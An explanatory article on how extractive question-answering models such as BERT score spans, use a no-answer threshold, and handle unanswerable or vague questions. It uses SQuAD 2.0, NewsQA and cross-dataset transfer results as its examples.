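# Extractive reading-comprehension models when the answer is missing or the question is implicit

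## How span extraction works and how a model declines to answer

In extractive reading comprehension, a system receives a passage and a question and answers with a span, a continuous stretch of the passage defined by its start and end positions. For the passage "John was born in New York" and the question "Where was John born?", the correct span is "New York". Much of the research on this task uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs.

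Every question in the first version of SQuAD, released in 2016, had its answer somewhere in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, pointed out that a model could therefore succeed by choosing the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like the answerable ones. A question counts as unanswerable if the passage does not supply the answer, even if the answer is common knowledge. The system should abstain on such questions by returning the null answer, an output that means the passage contains no answer.

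### From tokens to a span

Many later systems share a design from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT is a Google language model that learned general patterns of English by guessing hidden words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) turns it into a question-answering system.

The input is one row of tokens (words or pieces of words), consisting of a special opening token that carries no text, the question, a separator, the passage and a closing separator. BERT converts each token i into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, so "New" gets a different vector when the question is about birth than when it is about marriage. Fine-tuning adds two vectors of the same length, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The token's start score is the dot product S·Tᵢ (the sum of the products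 of their corresponding numbers), and its end score is E·Tᵢ. In the large version of BERT, each vector has 1,024 numbers, so question answering adds about 2,000 numbers to the 340 million in the pretrained model, which fine-tuning also adjusts.

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over all tokens k:

Pₛ(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

Pₑ(j) = exp(E·Tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(E·Tₖ)

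The span from token i to token j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Google's code for this step also discards spans that reach into the question or exceed a maximum length. Words in the middle of a span affect its score only through their influence on the vectors at its two ends.

In training, the model sees a question, a passage and the correct start a and end b, and the procedure adjusts all the numbers to reduce the loss:

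loss = −½ [log Pₛ(a) + log Pₑ(b)]

The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the correct start and end positions. Devlin and colleagues describe the objective as the sum of the two log probabilities, while the code averages them, which changes only the scale. The models in *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) still predict a start index and an end index.

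### The null answer as a span on the opening token

As described so far, the model must always pick a span. To let it abstain, Devlin and colleagues made the opening token also stand for "no answer". In every negative example (a training pair of question and passage labelled with the null answer), the correct start and the correct end are both that token. The loss function stays the same, so a negative example raises the opening token's two scores and lowers those of the passage tokens, while an answerable example raises the scores of the correct start and end and lowers the opening token's.

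At prediction time the null answer therefore has a score like any span. If C is the opening token's vector, the null score is S·C + E·C. The model answers only when

best span score > null score + τ

where τ (tau) is the threshold, the margin by which the best span must beat the null answer. Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1, the benchmark's main score, on the development set, a batch of labelled questions held back from training. With this scheme BERT's large version reached 83.1 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 5.1 points above the best earlier system.

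The threshold τ sets how many times as probable as the null answer a span must be for the model to return it. If we divide the span's probability, Pₛ(i) × Pₑ(j), by that of the null answer, the softmax denominators cancel, leaving exp(span score − null score). With τ at 0, the model takes the more probable of the two. With τ at 2, it answers only if the span is more than exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the null answer.

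The threshold in the code has the opposite sign to τ. The program subtracts the best span's score from the null score and abstains when the difference exceeds the threshold. A threshold of −2, which one user reported on GitHub, therefore corresponds to τ = 2 and makes the model more likely to abstain.

The code splits a passage that exceeds the input limit into overlapping windows. In training, it gives the null label to any window that lacks the full answer, even when the question is answerable. At prediction, it compares the best span from any window with the lowest null score from any window, so a single window with a low null score can cause it to return an answer for the whole passage. Most windows in a long document contain no answer, so *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (2019), which applied BERT to a dataset with much longer documents, discarded most of the null windows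 in training to balance them with the windows that contain answers.

### The threshold at work on one sentence

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, illustrate two kinds of unanswerable question with the sentence "John was born in New York". "Where did John marry?" is competitive because the sentence doesn't answer it but does contain a place, the type of answer it asks for. "When was John born?" is non-competitive because the sentence contains no time. Non-competitive questions should be easier to decline, since no span looks like an answer.

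The scores below are invented for illustration and come from no real model. They leave out the question's own tokens.

| Question and score | Opening token | John | was | born | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did John marry? (start) | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Where did John marry? (end) | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| When was John born? (start) | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
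| When was John born? (end) | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.2 |

For the marriage question, the best span starts at "New" and ends at "York", with a score of 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0. The null score is 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The span leads by 1.5, so with τ = 0 the model wrongly answers "New York". With τ = 2 it correctly abstains, because the span must lead by more than 2. For the date question, the best span is again "New York", at 4.2, but the null score is 5.5, so the model abstains at both settings. It would answer "New York" only if τ were below −1.3.

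Two answerable questions, again with invented scores, show what a higher threshold costs.

| Question | Correct output | Best span score | Null score | Lead of the span | Output at τ = 0 | Output at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was John born? | New York | 8.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 | New York | New York |
| What is John's birthplace? | New York | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | New York | null answer (wrong) |
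| Where did John marry? | null answer | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | New York (wrong) | null answer |
| When was John born? | null answer | 4.2 | 5.5 | −1.3 | null answer | null answer |

A model's output is an unsupported answer if it returns a span for a question the passage does not answer, and a needless abstention if it returns a null answer for a question the passage does answer. Moving τ from 0 to 2 replaces one of these errors with the other, and three of the four outputs are right at either setting. No value of τ gets all four right, because the unsupported "New York" has a bigger lead than the supported one in the birthplace question. The threshold only sets the cutoff in the ranking of questions, while training determines their order. A threshold also does not help when the model returns a wrong span for an answerable question.

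### Choosing the threshold, and other ways to abstain

The best threshold depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the data the model is used on. A third of the SQuAD 2.0 training examples are unanswerable, against about half of the development and test examples. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested older models that estimate the probability that a question has no answer, and found that a threshold tuned on development data did slightly better than taking the model's most probable output. They suspected that the difference in proportions was the reason. *U-Net* (2018) describes a system that scored about equally well on answerable and unanswerable questions at the default threshold of 0.5 on the probability that a question is unanswerable. Raising the threshold improved the score on unanswerable questions and lowered it on answerable ones, and the system used 0.7 for the official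 test.

A no-answer threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well the null-versus-span margin of a SQuAD-trained model separates unanswerable from answerable questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn unanswerable question gets a stronger no-answer signal than a randomly drawn answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The margin scored 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.70 on MS MARCO, a dataset of web search queries. The paper soundly advises calibrating thresholds on data from the domain where the system will run, but this can't fix the drop in AUROC, which reflects how well the margin ranks questions and does not depend on the threshold.

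Using the opening token is one of several ways to produce a null answer. In *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) appended a dummy word to the end of each passage for the model to select when there was no answer. They also trained the span detector jointly with a separate classifier that predicted whether the question was answerable. Joint training raised F1 on the development set from 70.7 to 72.2, and letting the classifier override the span detector added another half point. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) lists further options, including a confidence threshold for the predicted span and, in models that generate text, a special "no-answer" output.

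Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) argued in *Read + Verify* that a no-answer probability does not check the proposed answer itself. The model only compares two totals, with no separate step to test whether, for example, "John was born in New York" implies "John married in New York". Anything it has learned about whether the text supports an answer must already be in the vectors. Hu and colleagues added a second component that reads the candidate answer together with the text and checks whether the text entails it. The full system scored 74.2 F1 on the test set in August 2018, the best result at that time, but BERT passed it within months without any such check.

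### How the benchmark scores an abstention

SQuAD reports two numbers. Exact match counts an output as right only if it equals a reference answer. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, distributes in a copy, first strips capital letters, punctuation and articles from both texts. It then computes precision (the share of the output's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the output) and combines them:

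F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "New York" and the model returns "in New York", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8 while exact match is 0. Where annotators supplied several reference answers, the highest score counts. The method works well for systems that copy text but poorly for others. *SAGE-QA* (2026) points out that a generative model's correct paraphrase gets zero on exact match.

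On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and predicting any span scores 0, on both measures. Abstaining on an answerable question scores 0. The final score is the average over all questions, times 100.

A program that always returned the null answer would score 1 on each unanswerable question and 0 on the others, so its F1 would be the percentage of questions that are unanswerable. The SQuAD 2.0 test set has 4,332 unanswerable questions out of 8,862, which gives an F1 of 48.9. The development set has 5,945 out of 11,873, which gives 50.1. On the first SQuAD, where every question had an answer, the program would score 0.

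Scores on SQuAD 2.0 should be compared with the score a model gets by always abstaining. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 reached 66.3 on the test set, closer to that floor than to the human score of 89.5. Models have since passed the human score, and the top entry on Stanford University's leaderboard, from June 2021, scored 93.2.

Besides the ordinary score, the script can report the best F1 that any threshold would have given. The search starts from the score for abstaining on every question. It then goes through the questions from the lowest no-answer probability to the highest, adding the F1 for each answerable question and subtracting 1 for each unanswerable question on which the model gave a span. Because of this starting point, the "best F1" can never drop below 50.1 on the full development set, however poor the model. It also overstates the model's performance,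 because the search uses the correct labels of the questions it scores.

The same scoring also determines when a model should answer. Suppose the passage contains the answer with probability p, and the model's span would score an F1 of f if it does. Answering scores p × f on average and abstaining scores 1 − p, so answering is better when p exceeds 1/(1 + f). The break-even point is about 53% when f is 0.9 and 67% when f is 0.5. The benchmark thus sets how much an unsupported answer counts relative to a needless abstention. A hospital or a law firm might weigh these errors differently, and would then need a different threshold for the same model.

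An overall F1 also doesn't show which error a model tends to make. Hugging Face's *BERT-large finetuned on squad v2* reports F1 scores from one run on the development set of 79.6 on the 5,928 answerable questions, 83.5 on the 5,945 unanswerable ones and 81.6 overall. The model therefore gave unsupported answers to 980 unanswerable questions. The 79.6 is harder to interpret because needless abstentions, wrong spans and spans with an extra word all lower it.

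### Why such a model cannot ask what the question means

People often type implicit questions, which do not state in full what they want to know. Examples are "birthplace", "Why?", and a follow-up that makes sense only after the previous question. *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (Vakulenko, Tu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for questions that may need the preceding conversation to be understood, such as "What is its GDP?" asked just after a question about the city of Xi'an. Whether a question is implicit is separate from whether it is unanswerable. The John sentence contains an answer to the implicit question "birthplace", but not to the implicit question "wife" or the explicit question "When was John born?"

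A person who heard "wife" with no context would ask what the speaker wanted to know. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines span extraction as a task where the answer must be a continuous subsequence of the passage, and contrasts it with free answering, where the output can take any form. A span extractor therefore cannot ask a clarifying question or reword the query, as a system that generates text can, because neither output is in the passage.

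The code places whatever text it receives in the question slot, cuts it off if it is too long, and never tests whether it is a question. The network then assigns every token a start score and an end score, and the program adds the two for each candidate span. The output is a piece of the passage or an empty string, which is the null answer. A greeting, a random string of letters or a single keyword is processed the same way. The null answer therefore has to cover both a clear question that the passage does not answer and a query too vague to interpret. SQuAD 2.0 provides training examples of only the first case, because crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions as complete questions about the paragraph.

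Some developers still prefer extraction because of this same restriction. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) uses it for questions about research papers to avoid invented text. Its model marks individual words for extraction instead of scoring starts and ends. A cut-off again determines how much text is extracted, and a higher one made the extracted text more precise but missed more of the relevant text. Copied words are always in the source but may not answer the question, as with the reply "New York" to "Where did John marry?"

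## What SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA teach about missing answers

A model uses the unanswerable questions in its training data to learn when to abstain, so it matters how people wrote them. For SQuAD 2.0, writers read a paragraph and deliberately wrote questions it did not answer. The writers for NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, had not seen the article, and some of their questions had no answer in it.

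### Writing questions to defeat a paragraph

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each crowdworker a whole Wikipedia article from the first SQuAD and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to be on the paragraph's topic and mention people, places or things from it, because otherwise a model could detect unanswerable questions by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. For "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph should name some company. Otherwise a model could abstain whenever it found no company, without checking the date.

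Workers saw the existing answerable questions for each paragraph, and their instructions were to pick one and change it. The tutorial starts from "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?", which its sample paragraph answers. It then replaces the UN agency with "the local government", which the paragraph also mentions. The paragraph doesn't answer the new question, and the worker highlights the old answer as the plausible wrong one. The recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph, or under a minute and a half per question for a worker who wrote all five, so a small edit was the quickest way to do the job.

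Many crowdworkers seem to have written unanswerable questions by altering existing ones. Lee, Hwang and Cho (2020), in *SQuAD2-CR*, marked the words that make the question unanswerable in about 28,000 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable examples. Roughly half had a simple word change, such as a different date or an inserted "not". Another sixth had a changed phrase, and the rest had more complex changes or no connection to an existing question.

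The plausible answers often misled both systems and people. When the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested gave an unsupported answer, it exactly matched the span the worker had highlighted as plausible in 49% to 55% of cases. For human answerers, the figure was 46%.

Unanswerable questions make up a third of SQuAD 2.0's training data but half of its development data. This is because the dataset's creators dropped articles without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but kept them in the training set, where 157 of the 442 articles have only answerable questions.

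### The kinds of negatives in SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen negatives from the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Category | What the paragraph supports | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | Some hospital pharmacies decided to outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
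| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Entity, number or date swapped | The Third Assessment Report projected a sea level rise of 9–88 cm | What did the fourth report project? | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB, a broadcaster, waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
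| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle and came back | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
| Other neutral | A variant of the bacterium Y. pestis caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable after all | The paragraph contains the answer | | 7% |

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes all the categories except the last as forms of invalid premise. That fits the first five, where the question assumes something that the paragraph contradicts or does not support. It fits "Who discovered Y. pestis?" less well, because someone did discover the bacterium and the paragraph just doesn't name the person. This kind of question is what people most often mean by a missing answer, and it makes up about a quarter of the sample.

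The share of SQuAD 2.0 negatives that ask for information missing from the text varies with the classification. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) classified 230 negatives from 50 development paragraphs. The largest categories were false premises and "entity salad", at 21.3% each. Entity salad strings together names from the text, or invented ones, into a question that no text could answer. Another 16.1% were questions whose answer could plausibly have been in the text but wasn't. Lee and colleagues labelled 16,403 negatives and put only 6.3% of the training questions and 12.1% of the development questions in their "no information" class, which combines the impossible conditions and the neutral cases. Those two categories add up to 28% of the sample in the original SQuAD 2.0 paper. Lee and colleagues' method may explain part of the gap. They showed their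 annotators how a question differed from an answerable one with the same answer span, which makes an edit easy to see, and the annotators disagreed most often about the "no information" class.

On these labels, BERT's large version abstained correctly on 98.4% of negation questions and 89.4% of number swaps, but on only 72.5% of entity swaps and 71.7% of "no information" questions. ALBERT, a later variant of BERT, did better on every class but was also weakest on "no information", at 83.2%. The near-perfect scores on negation may mean that the models treat a word like "not" as a sign that the question has no answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) later exploited this weakness in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*.

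The "answerable" row is label noise. Seven in 100 is a small count, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and Yatskar found 10.9%. If the true rate is between 7% and 10.9%, 400 to 650 of the 5,945 negatives in the development set have an answer in the paragraph, and a model that finds it scores zero on the question. This would lower a perfect reader's F1 by 3.5 to 5.5 points. The same rate in the test set would make the highest achievable F1 about 95, not far above the leaderboard's top score of 93.2.

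### Asking about an article nobody has read

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, wanted questions that reflect curiosity, including ones the text might not answer. They collected their data in four stages:

1. They drew 12,744 CNN articles at random from about 90,000.
2. One group of crowdworkers saw only an article's headline and summary points, and wrote up to three questions about it.
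3. A second group read the full article and highlighted the answer. They could also choose the null answer if the article held too little information, or reject the question as nonsensical. On average 2.73 people answered each question.
4. A third group validated the 43.2% of questions on which the answerers had not agreed. They saw the article, the question and the proposed answers, and chose the best answer or rejected them all.

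In the final NewsQA data, at least two workers agreed on a span for 86.0% of the 119,633 questions and on the null answer for 9.5% (about 11,400). The remaining 4.5% (about 5,400) had no agreed answer.

In NewsQA's third stage, people could separate missing answers from unclear questions, which a span extractor cannot do. Trischler and colleagues suggested using the questions that annotators did not agree on as null examples, to train models that are "aware of poorly posed questions".

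NewsQA's instructions told question writers to avoid "how" and "why" questions, because their answers are not short, though "how many" and "how far" were allowed. Trischler and colleagues also rejected questions that shared too many words with the summary. Most importantly, they left the negatives out of their experiments. They trained and tested on 92,549, 5,166 and 5,126 questions, which together are the 86% with an agreed span, and left the detection of unanswerable questions for future work. The *Dataset Card for NewsQA* on Hugging Face lists a version with the same three counts. A model fine-tuned on that version would get no practice in abstaining, so a model described as "trained on NewsQA" may never have seen a negative example.

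Evaluators also differ in how they treat the null label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, accepts every answer that any crowdworker gave to a valid question, including "No Answer". If one worker highlighted a span and another found nothing, a model gets credit for either giving that span or abstaining. This is lenient on the hardest cases, where people disagreed about whether the article contains the answer.

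Rajpurkar and colleagues gave two reasons for not building on NewsQA's method. First, it yielded negatives at a rate of only 9.5%, so producing as many as SQuAD 2.0 has would take about 566,000 questions. Second, they found that some of the negatives did have answers and that others were out of scope, such as requests for a summary. The second complaint is fair for a span-extraction benchmark, but a system that must deal with whatever people type also has to handle out-of-scope requests, and SQuAD 2.0 has no examples of them to train on.

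Yatskar's comparison suggests that the kind of unanswerable question people write depends heavily on whether they can see the text. The questioners in QuAC, a dataset of dialogues about Wikipedia articles, could not see the text, and neither could NewsQA's. Of the 73 unanswerable QuAC questions in Yatskar's sample, 71.2% asked for information that could plausibly have been in the text, against 16.1% in SQuAD 2.0. None of the 73 had a false premise, as people who haven't read a text rarely contradict it so precisely.

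NewsQA's articles are also longer, averaging 616 words according to Microsoft's *NewsQA Dataset* page, while each SQuAD question comes with a single paragraph. An article of that length will usually name several people, places and dates, so many of NewsQA's unanswerable questions probably happen to have a plausible wrong answer in the text.

### Negatives made by a program

Producing negatives automatically is much cheaper than paying people to write them. Before SQuAD 2.0, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) made over two million this way in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They were extracting facts for a database by asking questions such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" of single sentences. To make a negative, they paired the question with a sentence stating a different fact about the same person, such as that Merkel is a German politician and Chancellor, and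 checked that the sentence did not contain the right answer.

Such a sentence often contains nothing that looks like an answer. Levy and colleagues examined 40 negatives and found a wrong answer of the right type in 14 of them, such as "Sarah Palin" in a sentence about John McCain's running mate when the question asks whom McCain married. The other 26 had no plausible answer, which gives the 65% that Rajpurkar and colleagues cite. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths. The model gave an unsupported answer to 2 of the 14 questions and to 1 of the other 26. The difference is in the expected direction but rests on three errors.

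Rajpurkar and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They built two alternatives to SQuAD 2.0 from the answerable SQuAD questions and automatic negatives:

- Retrieved negatives keep the question and replace its paragraph with another from the same article that shares many of the question's distinctive words.
- Rule-based negatives keep the paragraph and edit the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms.

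The F1 scores come from three systems, each trained and tested on each dataset. The datasets use the same articles, and their test sets contain about as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones.

| System | Retrieved negatives | Rule-based negatives | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The human-written negatives were the hardest for every system, and the rule-based ones were the easiest. Staying on topic is not enough to make a negative hard, since the rule-based questions do that and also use entity swaps and antonyms, the same kinds of edits that account for much of SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues point to the lack of variety in the rule-based questions, and a model can probably learn the patterns that a small set of fixed rules produces.

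In each column, though, the systems were trained and tested on the same type of negative. The 83.0 shows that retrieved negatives are easy to detect for a system trained on them, but the experiment did not test whether a system trained only on SQuAD 2.0 also detects them. An "easy" type of negative could still cause errors if the training data leave it out, which is one reason researchers later added generated negatives to improve transfer.

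### Questions from people who wanted the answer

Paid workers wrote the questions for SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examines unanswerable questions from people who wanted to know something. The questions come from Natural Questions, in which annotators tried to answer real Google searches from a Wikipedia page, and TyDi QA, for which native speakers of 11 languages wrote questions. Annotators found no answer for 50.1% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 59.9% of those in TyDi QA. They could choose "unanswerable" if the page had no answer or if the answer was spread over several paragraphs.

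Asai and Choi sorted 800 of these questions by cause, using only questions that all annotators had marked as unanswerable. Of the 450 from Natural Questions, 38% were ill-defined queries, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", where a reader can only guess what the person wanted. Another 25% asked for a simple fact that the page lacked, 20% needed a long explanation, 6% needed evidence from several places, and 8% were mistakes by annotators who had missed the answer. Only 3% rested on a false premise, compared with a fifth of the SQuAD 2.0 sample that Yatskar examined. The SQuAD 2.0 instructions also exclude ill-defined queries, the most common cause among these real searches. Of the 350 questions from TyDi QA, which covered five languages, 50% to 74% asked for a fact that the chosen page lacked, depending on the language, and only 2% to 14% were ill-defined. People who write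 a question on request seem to write more clearly than people typing into a search box.

Asai and Choi also measured how accurately a model can predict whether a question is answerable when it sees only the question. They compared this accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label and that of models that also read the passage. These passage-reading models differ between the datasets.

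| Dataset | Most common label | Question only | Question and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |

They took the question-only model's 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 as a sign that the crowdworkers had made their unanswerable questions look like ordinary ones. The baselines weaken this reading. A model that sees only the question beats always guessing the most common label by 13 points on SQuAD 2.0, 14 on Natural Questions and 12 on TyDi QA, so the wording reveals about as much in all three. The datasets differ more in how much the passage adds, which is 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 9 or 10 on the others. Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 conflict with a short paragraph that a model can check them against. On Natural Questions the label is less certain, and two annotators agreed on whether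 a question was answerable only 78.9% of the time.

The ill-defined queries were the easiest to decline. A model trained on Natural Questions wrongly answered 7.2% of them, compared with 24.1% of the questions whose fact was missing from the page. The classifier that saw only the question was wrong on 8.5% of the ill-defined queries. These models had seen many such queries labeled null during training, and the test included only unanswerable ones, so it does not show whether the models would also decline a vague query that the page does answer. Questions with missing facts were harder to decline when the page looked relevant. Asked "who sang the song angel of my life", with a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life", the model confidently returned "Billy Joel".

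Asai and Choi recommend that annotators edit an ambiguous query, or ask the person what they meant, instead of marking it as unanswerable. Many of the queries needed only a small edit.

### What lies outside the training examples

Almost all unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are complete questions about the given paragraph, which contains a plausible wrong answer. A model can do well on them by finding the sentence closest to the question and checking whether any detail conflicts. Davis lists several kinds of unanswerable question that occur in VizWiz, a set of photographs and spoken questions from blind people, but not in SQuAD. They include irrelevant questions, nonsense, and utterances that are not questions. Some VizWiz questions lack their first word or two because the recording started late. Yatskar's "entity salad" category is a kind of nonsense, but its questions are also complete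 and use names that fit the topic.

Four kinds of input therefore fall outside what a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 has practised, and each leads to a prediction.

- The question is non-competitive, like "When was John born?" asked of a sentence that names only a place. The model has rarely had to abstain for this reason, so such questions may be little or no easier for it than competitive ones.
- The passage is about something else. No sentence comes close to the question, so there is no detail to check. The model should do worse than one that has practised on retrieved negatives, and it should be most at risk when a few words happen to match, as in the Billy Joel case.
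- The query is a fragment, such as "birthplace" or "wife". Errors should go both ways, with needless abstentions on fragments that the passage answers and unsupported answers to those it doesn't. Fine-tuning on search queries should make abstention more common, possibly on answerable fragments too.
- The query is empty. The scores then depend on the passage alone, and no training example determines whether the span or the null answer should win. Models fine-tuned on the same data could behave differently here, and the same model could answer for one passage and abstain for the next.

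## Testing trained models on other datasets

Datasets differ in their kinds of questions, passages and missing answers, so a model's score on held-out questions from its own dataset is a poor guide to transfer, its performance on other kinds of data. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, measured transfer among five datasets. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT's base version (110 million parameters) on each of SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and QuAC, using the same training settings. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions, which the dataset's creators later paired with documents, in this case Wikipedia articles. Sen and Saffari then ran each model on all five development sets and scored the outputs with the SQuAD 2.0 script.

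They kept unanswerable questions in every dataset. For NewsQA, this meant restoring the ones that Trischler and colleagues had left out of their experiments. For Natural Questions, they used only searches for which an annotator had found a relevant paragraph, and asked the model for a short answer inside it. Leaving out searches where the page had nothing relevant makes this test easier than the one Asai and Choi studied.

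The table gives the F1 scores without QuAC, whose questions depend on an earlier conversation.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 24.7 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 60.1 |

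Each model performed best on the dataset it was trained on, and no model trained on another dataset beat it there. In earlier work, Yatskar found that models trained on one of SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and the dialogue dataset CoQA were ineffective on another, and *MultiQA* (2019) found that models overfit to their training dataset but became more robust when trained on several.

The SQuAD model lost 34.5 points when tested on NewsQA, while the NewsQA model lost only 8 when tested on SQuAD. Most of the apparent advantage of training on news questions rather than Wikipedia questions comes from the way SQuAD 2.0 scores abstention.

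### Scores near 50 on SQuAD 2.0

On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, three models trained on other datasets did little or no better than a program that always abstains, which scores 50.1. The TriviaQA model scored 49.8, the NewsQA model 52.1 and the Natural Questions model 53.5, although each had trained on more than 100,000 examples.

This doesn't show that they abstained on everything. The overall F1 is an average over 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable questions, so roughly

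overall F1 = 0.499 × F1 on answerable questions + 0.501 × F1 on unanswerable questions

and very different models can reach the NewsQA model's 52.1:

| F1 on unanswerable questions | F1 on answerable questions | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 52.1 |
| 80 | 24.1 | 52.1 |
| 50 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 25 | 79.3 | 52.1 |

The model in the first row almost never gives a correct answer. The model in the last row finds most of the answers that exist but also gives unsupported answers to three-quarters of the questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A user would notice the difference, but Sen and Saffari's cross-dataset scores don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so they can't show which row the NewsQA model is closest to.

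The paper reports a separate F1 on answerable questions for each model tested on its own dataset. The SQuAD model scored 78.5 on these and 75.6 overall, which implies about 73 on the unanswerable ones. It therefore made errors on the two types of question at similar rates.

The NewsQA test set, by contrast, seems to have few unanswerable questions. It has 5,666 questions, 500 more than the 5,166 answerable ones in Trischler and colleagues' development set. If those 500 are the restored unanswerable questions, always abstaining would score only 8.8. The SQuAD model scored 41.1, so it must have scored between about 35 and 45 on the answerable questions, depending on how much credit it got on the other 500. It therefore finds many answers in NewsQA, although this looked like the worse of the two directions of transfer. The TriviaQA model's 10.5 on NewsQA is close to the score for always abstaining,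 so there is little sign that the model found answers.

The same arithmetic suggests that the NewsQA model leans toward abstaining. It scored 60.1 overall on NewsQA and 56.3 on the answerable questions, which is possible only if it abstained on nearly all of the 500 unanswerable ones. An earlier BERT model had scored 66.8 on NewsQA without having to handle unanswerable questions. Sen and Saffari attribute their lower score to the questions they restored. But if their model got nearly all of those right, it lost its points on answerable questions, probably in part by abstaining needlessly.

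Article length is a likely reason. NewsQA passages in this study average 709 words, and the models read at most 384 tokens at a time. Many windows therefore lack the answer and are labeled null in training, so the model sees the null answer in far more than one in eleven training examples. TriviaQA's documents, which average 746 words, have the same problem. SQuAD's paragraphs average 120 words and usually fit in one window. If training on long articles teaches a model to abstain often, the first two rows of the table above are a better guess for the NewsQA model than the last two.

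Sen and Saffari also measured how easy each question was by counting how many of the five models got it right. Three or more models were right on over half of the SQuAD questions, while NewsQA had a larger share of questions that at most one model got right. They concluded that some test sets are easier than others. The SQuAD count depends partly on the unanswerable questions, because a model that always abstains gets half of the questions right.

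### Word overlap helps with one kind of question and hurts with the other

Sen and Saffari found that a question's difficulty was strongly related to its overlap with the passage, measured as the share of the question's words that also occur there. When overlap was high, more of the five models answered answerable questions correctly, but fewer abstained on unanswerable ones. They infer that the models treat shared words as a sign that an answer is present, and so give answers even when the passage contains none.

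Given the sentence "John was born in New York", a model that relies on word overlap would wrongly answer "Who was born in France?", an unanswerable question that Sulem and colleagues use as an example on a poster, because three of the question's five words occur in the sentence. It would wrongly abstain on the answerable question "What is John's birthplace?", because at most one of its four words does.

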